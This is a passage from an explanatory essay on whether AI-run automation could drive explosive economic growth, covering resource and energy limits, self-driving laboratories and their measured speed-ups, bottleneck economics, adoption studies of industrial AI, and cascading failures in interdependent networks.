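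Copper is the hardest case. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. According to an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times the present size would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in less than four years. Below roughly 0.1%, copper is trapped inside other minerals instead of forming its own grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder expects manufacturers to switch to aluminium, which is abundant and already used in most overhead power lines, though aluminium motors would be about 30% larger.

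The time it takes to open a mine may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of ore. In the comments on a cross-posted version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader put the usual wait at more than ten years from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 for construction. Davidson asked how much of that was bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go with robots on site day and night and ten times the spending. Nobody in the exchange had the answers, which matter because an economy that doubles every year would need the new mines within a few years.

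Davidson also argued that shortages of raw materials have never stopped growth before, so sceptics should explain why they would now. Another reader pointed out that the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 in the last 10,000 years. That record makes it unlikely that resources will stop the next tenfold increase, but it is much less reassuring about a thousandfold increase, which is about what a decade of yearly doublings would produce.

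Binder calculates that oil would run short first, since building enough factories and machines to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If plants ran day and night, he estimates, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year on fossil fuels, 0.50 on nuclear power, and 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. With nuclear or solar power, it would double in about a year and a half, before any construction delays. A reader objected that four hours of storage is nowhere near enough, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. In the later article he puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years.

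Solar power has its own limit, because a panel has to produce as much energy as went into making it before it can contribute a surplus. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cited a review that puts this payback time at one to four years, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. (If every new panel immediately helps to power the making of others, the shortest possible doubling time is about 70% of the payback time, but that leaves no energy for making anything else.) Another reader replied that no law of physics sets the payback time at a year, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles within days. That is a good argument about distant technology, but it doesn't apply to an economy that has to build with today's panels, as Binder's does.

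Computer chips may be the weakest part of the calculation. One reader of the technical series suspected that the most advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck because of their long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for delays by building a larger chip industry. But he said he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. The gear reducers show how that could happen. Even with 402 industries, the tables average over a huge number of products, so a shortage of one precision part could stop an assembly line without showing up in the figures for the industry that makes it.

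None of these objections rules out rapid growth, and most would delay the next doubling without preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's. Their claim is more modest than Binder's. Ten times a 3% annual growth rate is 30%, which would double output in about 2.6 years.

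### What has to be true of AI

All of these forecasts of self-reproducing industry start with AI that can already do the work. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. He adds that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so a fairly simple machine can do skilled work if its controller is competent. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also leans towards thinking that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware.

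The precedent is encouraging, but people operated those arms. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job. His calculation also assumes somebody has already built AI that can run a mine or repair a furnace, at a cost comparable to his estimates. A writer who cross-posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair. Slow adoption by companies and tasks that resist automation could each delay the process further.

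Connected machines would still need that AI. The factories in these forecasts would be cyber-physical systems and would have to exchange orders and parts, but the growth in Binder's model comes from replacing workers with robots and computing. A data link therefore helps only if it replaces some of those workers.

Suppose a plant has 100 machines and 20 workers, and a new network lets each worker look after twice as many machines. The company can then install another 100 machines without hiring anyone. To install 100 more after that, it has to hire ten more workers, whom the network cannot supply.

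## Estimating how far automated laboratories speed up research

The factories in Binder's model copy themselves with 2017 technology, and their growth is only exponential. For doubling times to keep shrinking, the technology has to keep improving. Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, are the cyber-physical systems that work most directly on improving technology.

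### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants a metal film that conducts electricity as well as possible, and it can vary the mix of metals and the oven temperature. After ten experiments, the best film scores 52. A statistical model then predicts a score, with a margin of error, for each untried recipe. It predicts 50, give or take 2, for one recipe and 45, give or take 15, for another. The software picks the second recipe because, although it will probably score lower, it might reach 60, while the first could at best match the record.

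The software then turns its choice into instructions for the machines. Robots make and heat the film, an instrument measures it, and it scores 58. The model raises its predictions for similar recipes, narrows their margins of error and chooses again. Engineers call this way of choosing Bayesian optimisation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same cycle and credits Eve, an earlier system for drug discovery, with establishing it.

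Like the heated tank's controller, the laboratory measures and responds. But instead of working to a set point, such as the tank's 70 °C, it keeps searching for a higher score until the film is good enough or the money runs out. The cycle does not build a second laboratory or improve the existing one.

### Counting experiments

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to measure the speed-up. Its main measure is the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The reference is usually random sampling. If one recipe in a hundred is good enough, the chance that n random tries all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = 69. An algorithm that finds a good enough recipe in about 12 experiments has an acceleration factor of about 6.

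The median of the published factors is also six. They range from 1.3 to 100 and tend to be higher when there are more variables to adjust. Only 40% of the 111 studies in the review's search directly tried to benchmark performance, and researchers may be less keen to publish poor results.

The choice of target can greatly change the speed-up factor. In a search for tough mechanical structures, the algorithm's speed-up factor was 18 when the target was the best design from a systematic grid, but 56 when the target was the best design the algorithm itself had found.

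The measured speed-up also depends on which experiments are counted. Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals, has a factor of 37.5. It first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the possible recipes, trained its model on them, and then beat their best result within four rounds. The factor appears to be 150 divided by 4. If the algorithm's total included the 150 training experiments, as it would for anyone starting from nothing, there would be no speed-up.

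The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulation based on earlier measurements, as do many of the others. These simulations don't seem to inflate the median. The seven factors from laboratories that physically ran both searches have a median of 18, although three of the seven come from one research group.

Comparisons with people would be more useful than comparisons with random sampling, but they are rare. In a simple simulated problem with one variable, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10. Shields and colleagues set a harder test, in which 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to raise the yield of a reaction using results from a large set of earlier experiments. The chemists were ahead by 15% over the first five choices. By the fifteenth choice, the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within fifty it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists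 found. This is good evidence that the method can beat experts once people have chosen the reaction and listed the options.

The lead over random sampling also fades with more experiments. Adesiji and colleagues compared the best result each method had found after the same number of experiments. The gap was widest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because random sampling eventually finds good recipes too.

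The acceleration factor counts experiments rather than days, so it can understate the gain in speed. If an automated laboratory needs a sixth as many experiments as a student and runs four times as many a day, it finishes the bench work 24 times as fast. That figure leaves out the months people spend building the laboratory, deciding what to measure and repairing equipment. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock but still need people to fix the robots.

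### The A-Lab's 41 materials

Computers can predict new compounds much faster than chemists can make them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California built the A-Lab to close that gap. Its robots make inorganic compounds from powders, following recipes that software derives from published papers and the lab's earlier attempts. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

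After each attempt, the A-Lab directs X-rays at the powder to identify what it has made, and software compares the resulting pattern with the one the target compound should produce. A good match can be misleading because compounds with nearly the same arrangement of atoms can produce nearly the same pattern, and because the powder may be a mixture. Crystallographers objected that the patterns did not conclusively identify the compounds. They also disputed the claim that the materials were new.

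In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) conceded that readers could misunderstand their claim of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They also dropped one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, and reanalysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63% (36 of 57 targets).

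The claim that the laboratory could make its intended compounds held up fairly well in the new analysis, which reviewers checked. The loss of the novelty claim is more serious for a forecast of runaway technology, because remaking a known compound adds little to what people can build. It also took more than two years to settle what powders the robots had made in 17 days. The corrected figure is a success rate, so it doesn't show how long a team of chemists would have taken to work through the same list.

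### An AI model at the bench

In October 2026 Google described a system in which an AI agent designs molecules, plans the tests, has a liquid-handling robot run them and uses the results to revise its designs. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), software called VERID keeps a digital copy of the workbench that tracks the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. VERID checks each command for errors, such as a collision or the wrong container, before sending it.

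In a test with myoglobin, a muscle protein, the agent identified a molecule as an improvement. A control, a comparison sample meant to expose false positives, then showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

The control was probably the most important part of the experiment. Without it, the agent would have used the false success in its next designs, much as a misread X-ray pattern could mislead the A-Lab. But one improved round doesn't establish an acceleration factor, because there was no reference method to compare it with. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot.

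*Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes another such laboratory, where software proposes biological hypotheses, robots test them, and software analyses the results. Several AI systems have produced findings confirmed in laboratories, but Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, still considers the evidence for a complete loop "often anecdotal". A biological test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question, whereas in mathematics a program can check huge numbers of candidate solutions at almost no cost.

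### Whether the bottleneck goes away

AI may already be producing ideas faster than scientists can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

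Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. Research can also speed up while the backlog grows. A group that used to think of five ideas a week and test all five had no backlog. If it now thinks of twenty and tests ten, it learns twice as much, but its backlog grows by ten ideas a week. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined how good the untested hypotheses were, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

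Usage records show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI model. A summary by the Korean developers' site PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of the sessions. Scientists used Claude least for data that somebody has to collect physically, such as clinical and biochemical measurements.

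Self-driving laboratories may be a remedy for some chemistry, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that only a limited range of experiments can be automated so far. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

Suppose a drug research group has twenty ideas a week and can test ten. One tested idea in ten deserves a trial in animals, and the animal facility can handle two trials a week. The backlog of untested ideas grows by ten a week, while the facility runs only one trial a week. An automated laboratory that can test sixty ideas a week soon clears the backlog and then keeps up with the twenty new ideas, which yield two candidates a week and fill the facility. If AI raises the flow of ideas to sixty a week, six candidates arrive each week and four of them have to wait for a trial. The laboratory now tests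 six times as many ideas as the group did by hand, but the number of animal trials has only doubled.

The doubling is progress, and the group could build a second animal facility. But drugs that pass animal tests would then wait for clinical trials, which laboratory robots don't shorten. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that propose large numbers of new drug molecules. In drug research, automated laboratories would mostly move the bottleneck to a later stage. They come closer to removing it where the laboratory's own measurement is the final test, as with a film that only has to conduct well.

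Checking AI output also takes time. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking gains a little over five. Codreanu told Gamble that he expects some checking to remain even if the models become very good, because replication and clinical testing are part of the scientific method.

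### Ideas that get harder to find

Faster laboratories also have to offset a decline in research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It found that research effort was rising substantially across many industries, products and firms while productivity fell sharply. For example, maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

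The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that semiconductor research productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. If automated laboratories suddenly made all chip research six times as productive, the gain would offset about 26 years of decline. This assumption is generous, because the median factor of 6 applies only to the search for a recipe.

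The speedup would probably run out sooner, because researchers would use up ideas faster and so make new ones scarcer faster. At the historical pace, density doubles five times in ten years. If research productivity halves with every five doublings, however long they take, and the number of researchers stays the same, density would at first double every four months instead of every two years. A doubling would take eight months after about two and a half years, and sixteen months after about seven years. After about twelve years, the pace would be back to one doubling every two years and still slowing.

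This does not rule out runaway growth. On the same assumption, research effort has to double only once for every five doublings of density to keep the pace steady. If better chips let automated laboratories double their research effort each time density doubled, effort would grow much faster than productivity fell, and progress would accelerate. In the past, the extra effort came from hiring people, and better chips did not increase the supply of engineers. Bloom and colleagues' result therefore counts most strongly against forecasts in which people still do an essential part of the research. Chips may also be an unusually favourable case, since few other technologies have kept doubling so quickly for so long.

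### A faster pace and an accelerating one

Automating a laboratory can produce a one-time increase in the speed of research. Suppose a field finds ten useful materials a year, then automates its laboratories and works six times faster. It finds sixty the next year, an increase of 500%, and if nothing else changes, it will find sixty in each of the following two years. Treating the 500% increase as an annual growth rate would wrongly predict 360 and 2,160 for those two years.

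The scenarios in Anthropic's report put the gain in research output in statistics and computer science at about twofold with current AI, and at most 15 or 16 times if AI took over every step that isn't physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) put the higher figure in its headline. The scenario stops at that figure because no non-physical steps would be left to automate, though the rise from 2 to 16 is easily mistaken for the start of a steep curve. The report presents the figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts. A sixteenfold gain would still be enormous, nearly as large as the 18-fold loss of productivity in chip research since the early 1970s.

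In the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^p, a one-time speed-up multiplies a and leaves p unchanged. If p is 1 and a rises sixfold from 0.14 to 0.84, the doubling time falls from five years to about ten months and stays there, so the growth is still exponential.

For growth to accelerate, the laboratories would have to keep making research faster, for instance by discovering better instruments for the next generation. Codreanu and colleagues use the economists' phrase "invention of a method of invention" for a technology that lastingly speeds up productivity growth. One way to look for this effect would be to give successive laboratories the same problem. Suppose random sampling finds a recipe in 69 experiments, while laboratories built in 2026, 2028 and 2030 need 12, 6 and 3. The acceleration factor would then be doubling every two years. The doubling could not last long, because even a perfect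 model needs one experiment to confirm its prediction, which limits the factor for that problem to 69. Any further gain would have to come from faster experiments, or from harder problems on which random sampling does much worse.

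## Finding the work that still needs people

Suppose a gearbox takes 100 hours to make, including 5 hours of work that a person has to do by hand. If machines do the other 95 hours of work ten times as fast, the gearbox takes 14.5 hours. If they work a hundred times as fast, it takes just under 6. Even if the machines needed no time at all, the person's 5 hours would remain, so nobody could make a gearbox more than 20 times as fast as before.

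### The bottleneck rule

If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s without exceeding it. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share left to people | Rest of the work 10 times as fast | Rest of the work 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
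|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The limit matters little at first. When machines are only ten times as fast, cutting the human share from 5% to 1% raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 9.2. When they are a hundred times as fast, the same cut triples the speed-up. By then, the person's 5 hours have also gone from a twentieth of the total time to about five-sixths, which gives the factory's owner a strong reason to automate some of them, and s can then fall.

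### What freed workers can do

Binder accepts the figure of 20 but sees it as room to grow. He argues that if people still have to handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. If twenty people in a workshop each spent a twentieth of the week on the manual step, all twenty could do that step full time once the other steps are automated, and finish 20 times as many gearboxes.

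Each gearbox would still need its 5 hours. With more people, a factory can work on more gearboxes at once, which is usually the goal. Extra people help much less when each step has to wait for the one before, as when engineers build a prototype, test it and use the result to design the next one. The argument also assumes that the freed workers can do the task that remains. An office clerk might learn to pack boxes in a day, but learning to repair a furnace takes far longer.

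A 20-fold expansion takes a little over four years at one doubling a year, which is roughly Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. After that, with the same number of workers, production can double again only if the human work in each product halves. Binder thinks people will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by then. His best reason is that AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones after a few doublings, so a lot of effort could go into the problem. But the last tasks will tend to be the hardest to automate, and four years is not much time to work out how.

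### Economists' models of scarce tasks

Many economists expect the remaining tasks, which they call weak links, to hold growth back for much longer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that the computer on a desk today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive.

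Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into a model. Total output Y depends on the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of many tasks:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite even if the others are unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite studies of how easily machines replace labour, in which most estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat these estimates as upper limits for σ.

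Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at about a third of the American economy. Unlimited free office work would raise output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The smaller figure therefore depends on a σ estimated from the past, when no technology had taken over a whole class of work like this. The history of computers gives some support for a low σ, since their share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously.

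If machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well, the formula would give a gain of 3.6 times, far below Binder's 20, because it keeps the output of the other 5% unchanged. If people had been spread evenly across all the tasks and then moved to the remaining ones, each of those would have 20 times as many workers, and total output would rise about 72-fold. The model is therefore consistent with Binder's point about freed workers, and it gives a larger gain than his fixed recipes do.

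The two sides may also mean different things by 5%. Binder counts the tasks that people do now, while Jones and Tonetti count every task in production and estimate that machines already do 81% of those in American private business. If people's share fell from 19% to 5%, each remaining task would have less than four times as many workers.

The two analyses differ mainly in how soon they assume machines take over the last tasks. Binder's calculation begins after AI has learned to do almost all the work. Jones and Tonetti begin with today's economy and simulate two rates of change. In the slower one, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, and economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the faster one, the whole economy automates like the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless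 some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

Both sides therefore expect explosive growth if automation is complete. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in 2019. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of that paper, bottlenecks may restrain growth, but it could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts these papers with the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor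 also objects to the timing, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones assumes and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040 as a result.

The historical rate of automation is uncertain. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. From figures like these, they calculate the strength of the feedback between automation and new ideas, which makes growth explode if it is above 1. They get 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. If the true rate in private business were half as high, their approximate formula would give about 0.6. In the slower simulation, whether some tasks always need people makes no visible difference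 for 75 years, so growth statistics may not reveal the answer for a long time.

Binder also questions which tasks matter. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people may still have to help a patient with dementia through a confused night, run a kindergarten or rewire a renovated building. Binder replies that an economy of machines can grow without babysitters, doctors or lawyers. Care would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but factories could still build more factories. This is a good answer for forecasts about robots or steel, because only the rewiring resembles work that a growing network of factories would need. Such forecasts depend on how much mining, building, setup and repair work still needs people.

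### The claim that people will always be needed

A group of production engineers has argued that some of that work will always need people. In *Machine Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems and Manufacturing Singularity*, Putnik, Shah and colleagues (2020) define a "manufacturing singularity" as the point after which the software that runs manufacturing is fully independent of people. It would design products and new machine tools, schedule production, study the market and improve itself. They propose to measure how close industry has come by the number of human jobs that AI affects or eliminates. Their definition requires complete autonomy but no particular speed of growth, so a factory could meet it and then make the same number of shavers every year.

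Putnik and colleagues consider programs that learn a general rule from examples. Examples are enough for simple kinds of rule, but for more complex kinds the program also needs an "oracle", something that can tell it whether a proposed answer is right. They argue that an oracle implies a human, and conclude that people must stay at the centre of the process.

In the second part of the work, Putnik, Shah and colleagues (2021) report four experiments on a small manufacturing cell with a storage buffer and three machine tools. Each place in the cell has a letter, so a part that goes from the buffer (z) to a machine (a) and back has the route z–a–z. The permitted routes are like sentences in a language, and the program has to learn the grammar, the short list of rules that produces them. The measure of human intervention is the number of times the program had to consult the oracle.

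| Experiment | Kind of grammar | Examples given | Rules learned | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simpler | correct routes only | 110 | 142 |
| 2 | simpler | correct and incorrect routes | 16 | 146 |
| 3 | simpler, with a different algorithm | correct routes only | 12 | not applicable |
| 4 | more complex | correct and incorrect routes | 7 | 2,148 |

In the fourth experiment, the number of questions rose steeply as the routes got longer. A route that visited one machine led to 19 questions, one that visited two led to 275, and one that visited all three led to 1,854. This is good evidence that this learning method can create a lot of work for whoever answers. Answering all 2,148 questions at ten seconds each would take about six hours, and Putnik and colleagues expect larger problems to need several thousand answers.

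None of this shows that a person has to do the answering. The third experiment produced a grammar without an oracle, although people still chose the examples. In the 2020 paper, an oracle can also be a database or a deduction system. In this small cell, a program with a list of the permitted routes could answer every question about them. Putnik and colleagues have experimented with automating the oracle, but they argue that a human is still "behind" it because someone wrote the program. By that standard, no machine could count as independent. The standard also doesn't distinguish a factory that needs a hundred technicians every day from one whose programmer retired thirty years ago.

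They call the work "a kind of position paper" and write that their method can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. They concede that the physical part of manufacturing may come to run without people, but they claim that the "soft" part, which includes decisions and learning, will not.

Some of that soft work has already moved to machines. AI systems now solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a proof-checking program can serve as the oracle by confirming each step of a proof. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Automatic tests can check the code that AI writes instead, again without a person supplying the answers. These examples count against the argument that difficult learning always needs human answers.

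They are weaker evidence against the claim that people are still needed in 2026. Binder compares watching Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop to watching a child with a lemonade stand. A shop has no proof checker to catch mistakes, and the effects of a bad decision about stock may take weeks to appear. Jones notes that people still have to decide which hypothesis is worth testing. Neither observation shows that people will always be needed.

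### Inside factories described as unmanned

The most automated plants are called "lights-out" factories, because machines can work in the dark. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has run one since 2001. *Business 2.0* magazine reported in 2003 that robots there were building about 50 other robots per 24-hour shift and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

Robots that build robots are close to the self-reinforcing feedback in forecasts of runaway growth, but the 30-day figure applies to a line that is already running and makes a product people have designed. People still have to install the machines, program them for each new model and repair them when they fail. The plant also buys many of its materials and parts from a much larger economy that still relies on human workers.

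A Philips factory at Drachten in the Netherlands shows more clearly where people still work. *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, a 2012 New York Times article by John Markoff, described 128 camera-guided robot arms assembling electric shavers there, three shifts a day, all year round. One arm put three bends in a pair of connector wires and slipped them into holes almost too small to see. The arms moved so fast that they were enclosed in glass cages to protect the people supervising them. The factory still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China that assembled shavers by hand. Other accounts mention only nine people, who check quality at the end of the line, so comparisons between "unmanned" factories depend on which jobs are counted.

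Both factories suit older robots because they make large numbers of nearly identical products. Binder explains that industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than people, but because they could not see or think, engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. AI could take over much of that programming. Repair may be harder to automate, since a machine can fail in a way nobody has seen before, and a technician may have to reach behind it to find the fault. A plant's repair hours per machine are therefore a better guide to the work that still needs people than the number of robots on its assembly line.

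### Early losses and later gains

A few famous factories may be unlike the rest. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers across the United States. In a mandatory 2021 survey, plants reported whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and scheduling, and whether they had technologies such as machine vision. A second dataset tracks about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

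AI use was associated with lower productivity at first. A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher produced 1.33% less from the same labour, equipment and materials. Successful plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the harm, so McElheran and colleagues also used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of AI, and estimated a loss of about 44%. This larger figure applies to plants whose decision to use AI depended on whether they had workers with the right skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical of digitally advanced companies.

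They attribute the losses to the cost of changing how a plant works. Software that learns to run a production line may have to try settings that turn out worse than the old ones. Improving one step can also make half-finished goods pile up before the next, and AI use was indeed associated with larger stocks of unfinished goods. It was also associated with more spending on robots and, in the short run, fewer workers.

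Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well. McElheran and colleagues illustrate such practices with an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to correct the process. This is also a feedback loop, with people as the sensors. A plant that installs AI and stops using the whiteboards may lose information it wasn't collecting any other way.

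The early adopters that survived grew faster later. Economists call this pattern of a dip followed by a rise a J-curve. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which the sector as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs.

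These gains are real but small, and they were measured only among firms that survived. The performance data end in 2022, so they cover older kinds of AI and miss almost all the effects of language models. They also don't show when the average plant recovered its losses.

The study comes closest to measuring a benefit of connection in its results for companies with several plants. Plants that did not use AI, but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere, had about 40% higher labour productivity. McElheran and colleagues suggest that what an AI system learns in one factory can help others in the same company. The estimate comes from the same kind of method as the 44% loss, so it may also apply only to certain plants. A company might also have moved work from a disrupted plant to its other plants. Even if shared learning explains the whole increase, it could be a one-time gain.

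### Slow adoption

Few factories had reached the dip by 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI that year, although most had digital systems of some kind. Cost and a lack of suitable uses limited adoption. The figure is five years old, so it is a poor guide to how many plants use AI now, but it shows that having digital equipment did not quickly lead to using AI.

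The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work, which they expect to take decades. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor without changing anything else. The large gains came nearly forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm, because people will want evidence that a system is safe before they depend on it.

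The losses that McElheran and colleagues measured fit this account well. So do remarks by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.55% in total over ten years. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he had expected, but maintained that companies were still slow to use them in production. Binder criticizes forecasts like Acemoglu's for assuming that AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. Acemoglu's partial concession on capability does not affect his point about slow adoption.

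Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay automation. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he thinks a few more years of adoption make little difference. He also expects capable AI workers to enter the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that competition can force a firm to adopt even a slightly better technology once its rivals have it.

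Binder is right that a slow start does not rule out rapid growth later. But a twenty-year delay could make a prediction of a singularity within thirty years wrong, even if the mechanism works exactly as described. The comparison with new employees also assumes that the AI can learn a job from the people and documents in the factory. The systems in the Census study could not, and the plants had to change to suit them.

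The effect of the delay also depends on whether it happens once or in every round of growth. If the first version of an AI system takes three years to install but later ones arrive as software updates, all the later growth starts three years late. But if plants have to rearrange their machines and retrain their technicians for every version, what Ord calls the generation time can't fall below three years, however quickly the AI improves.

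## Checking whether connected systems stay reliable as they grow

Connections between machines can spread failures as well as readings and commands. Power stations depend on computers for control, and the computers depend on power stations for electricity, so a fault in either can spread to the other and come back larger. If such faults spread further as systems grew, they might repeatedly halt that growth.

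### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this with two networks, one of power stations and one of computers. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. A station or computer (a "node") also stops working if it is cut off from the largest connected group in its own network (the "main cluster").

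Suppose lightning disables one station. Its partner computer fails, and so do three other computers that were linked to the main cluster only through it. Their three partner stations then shut down, which may isolate more stations. The failures continue until no more nodes lose their partner or their connection.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. If the links are random, the chance that a node has no link to the main cluster is e^(−kP). For a single network this gives

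P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))

In the coupled pair, a station and its partner must both have a link to their main clusters, so the term in brackets is squared:

P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))²

The table shows the solutions when nodes have four links on average.

| Nodes lost at first | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
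| 39% | 54% | 0% |
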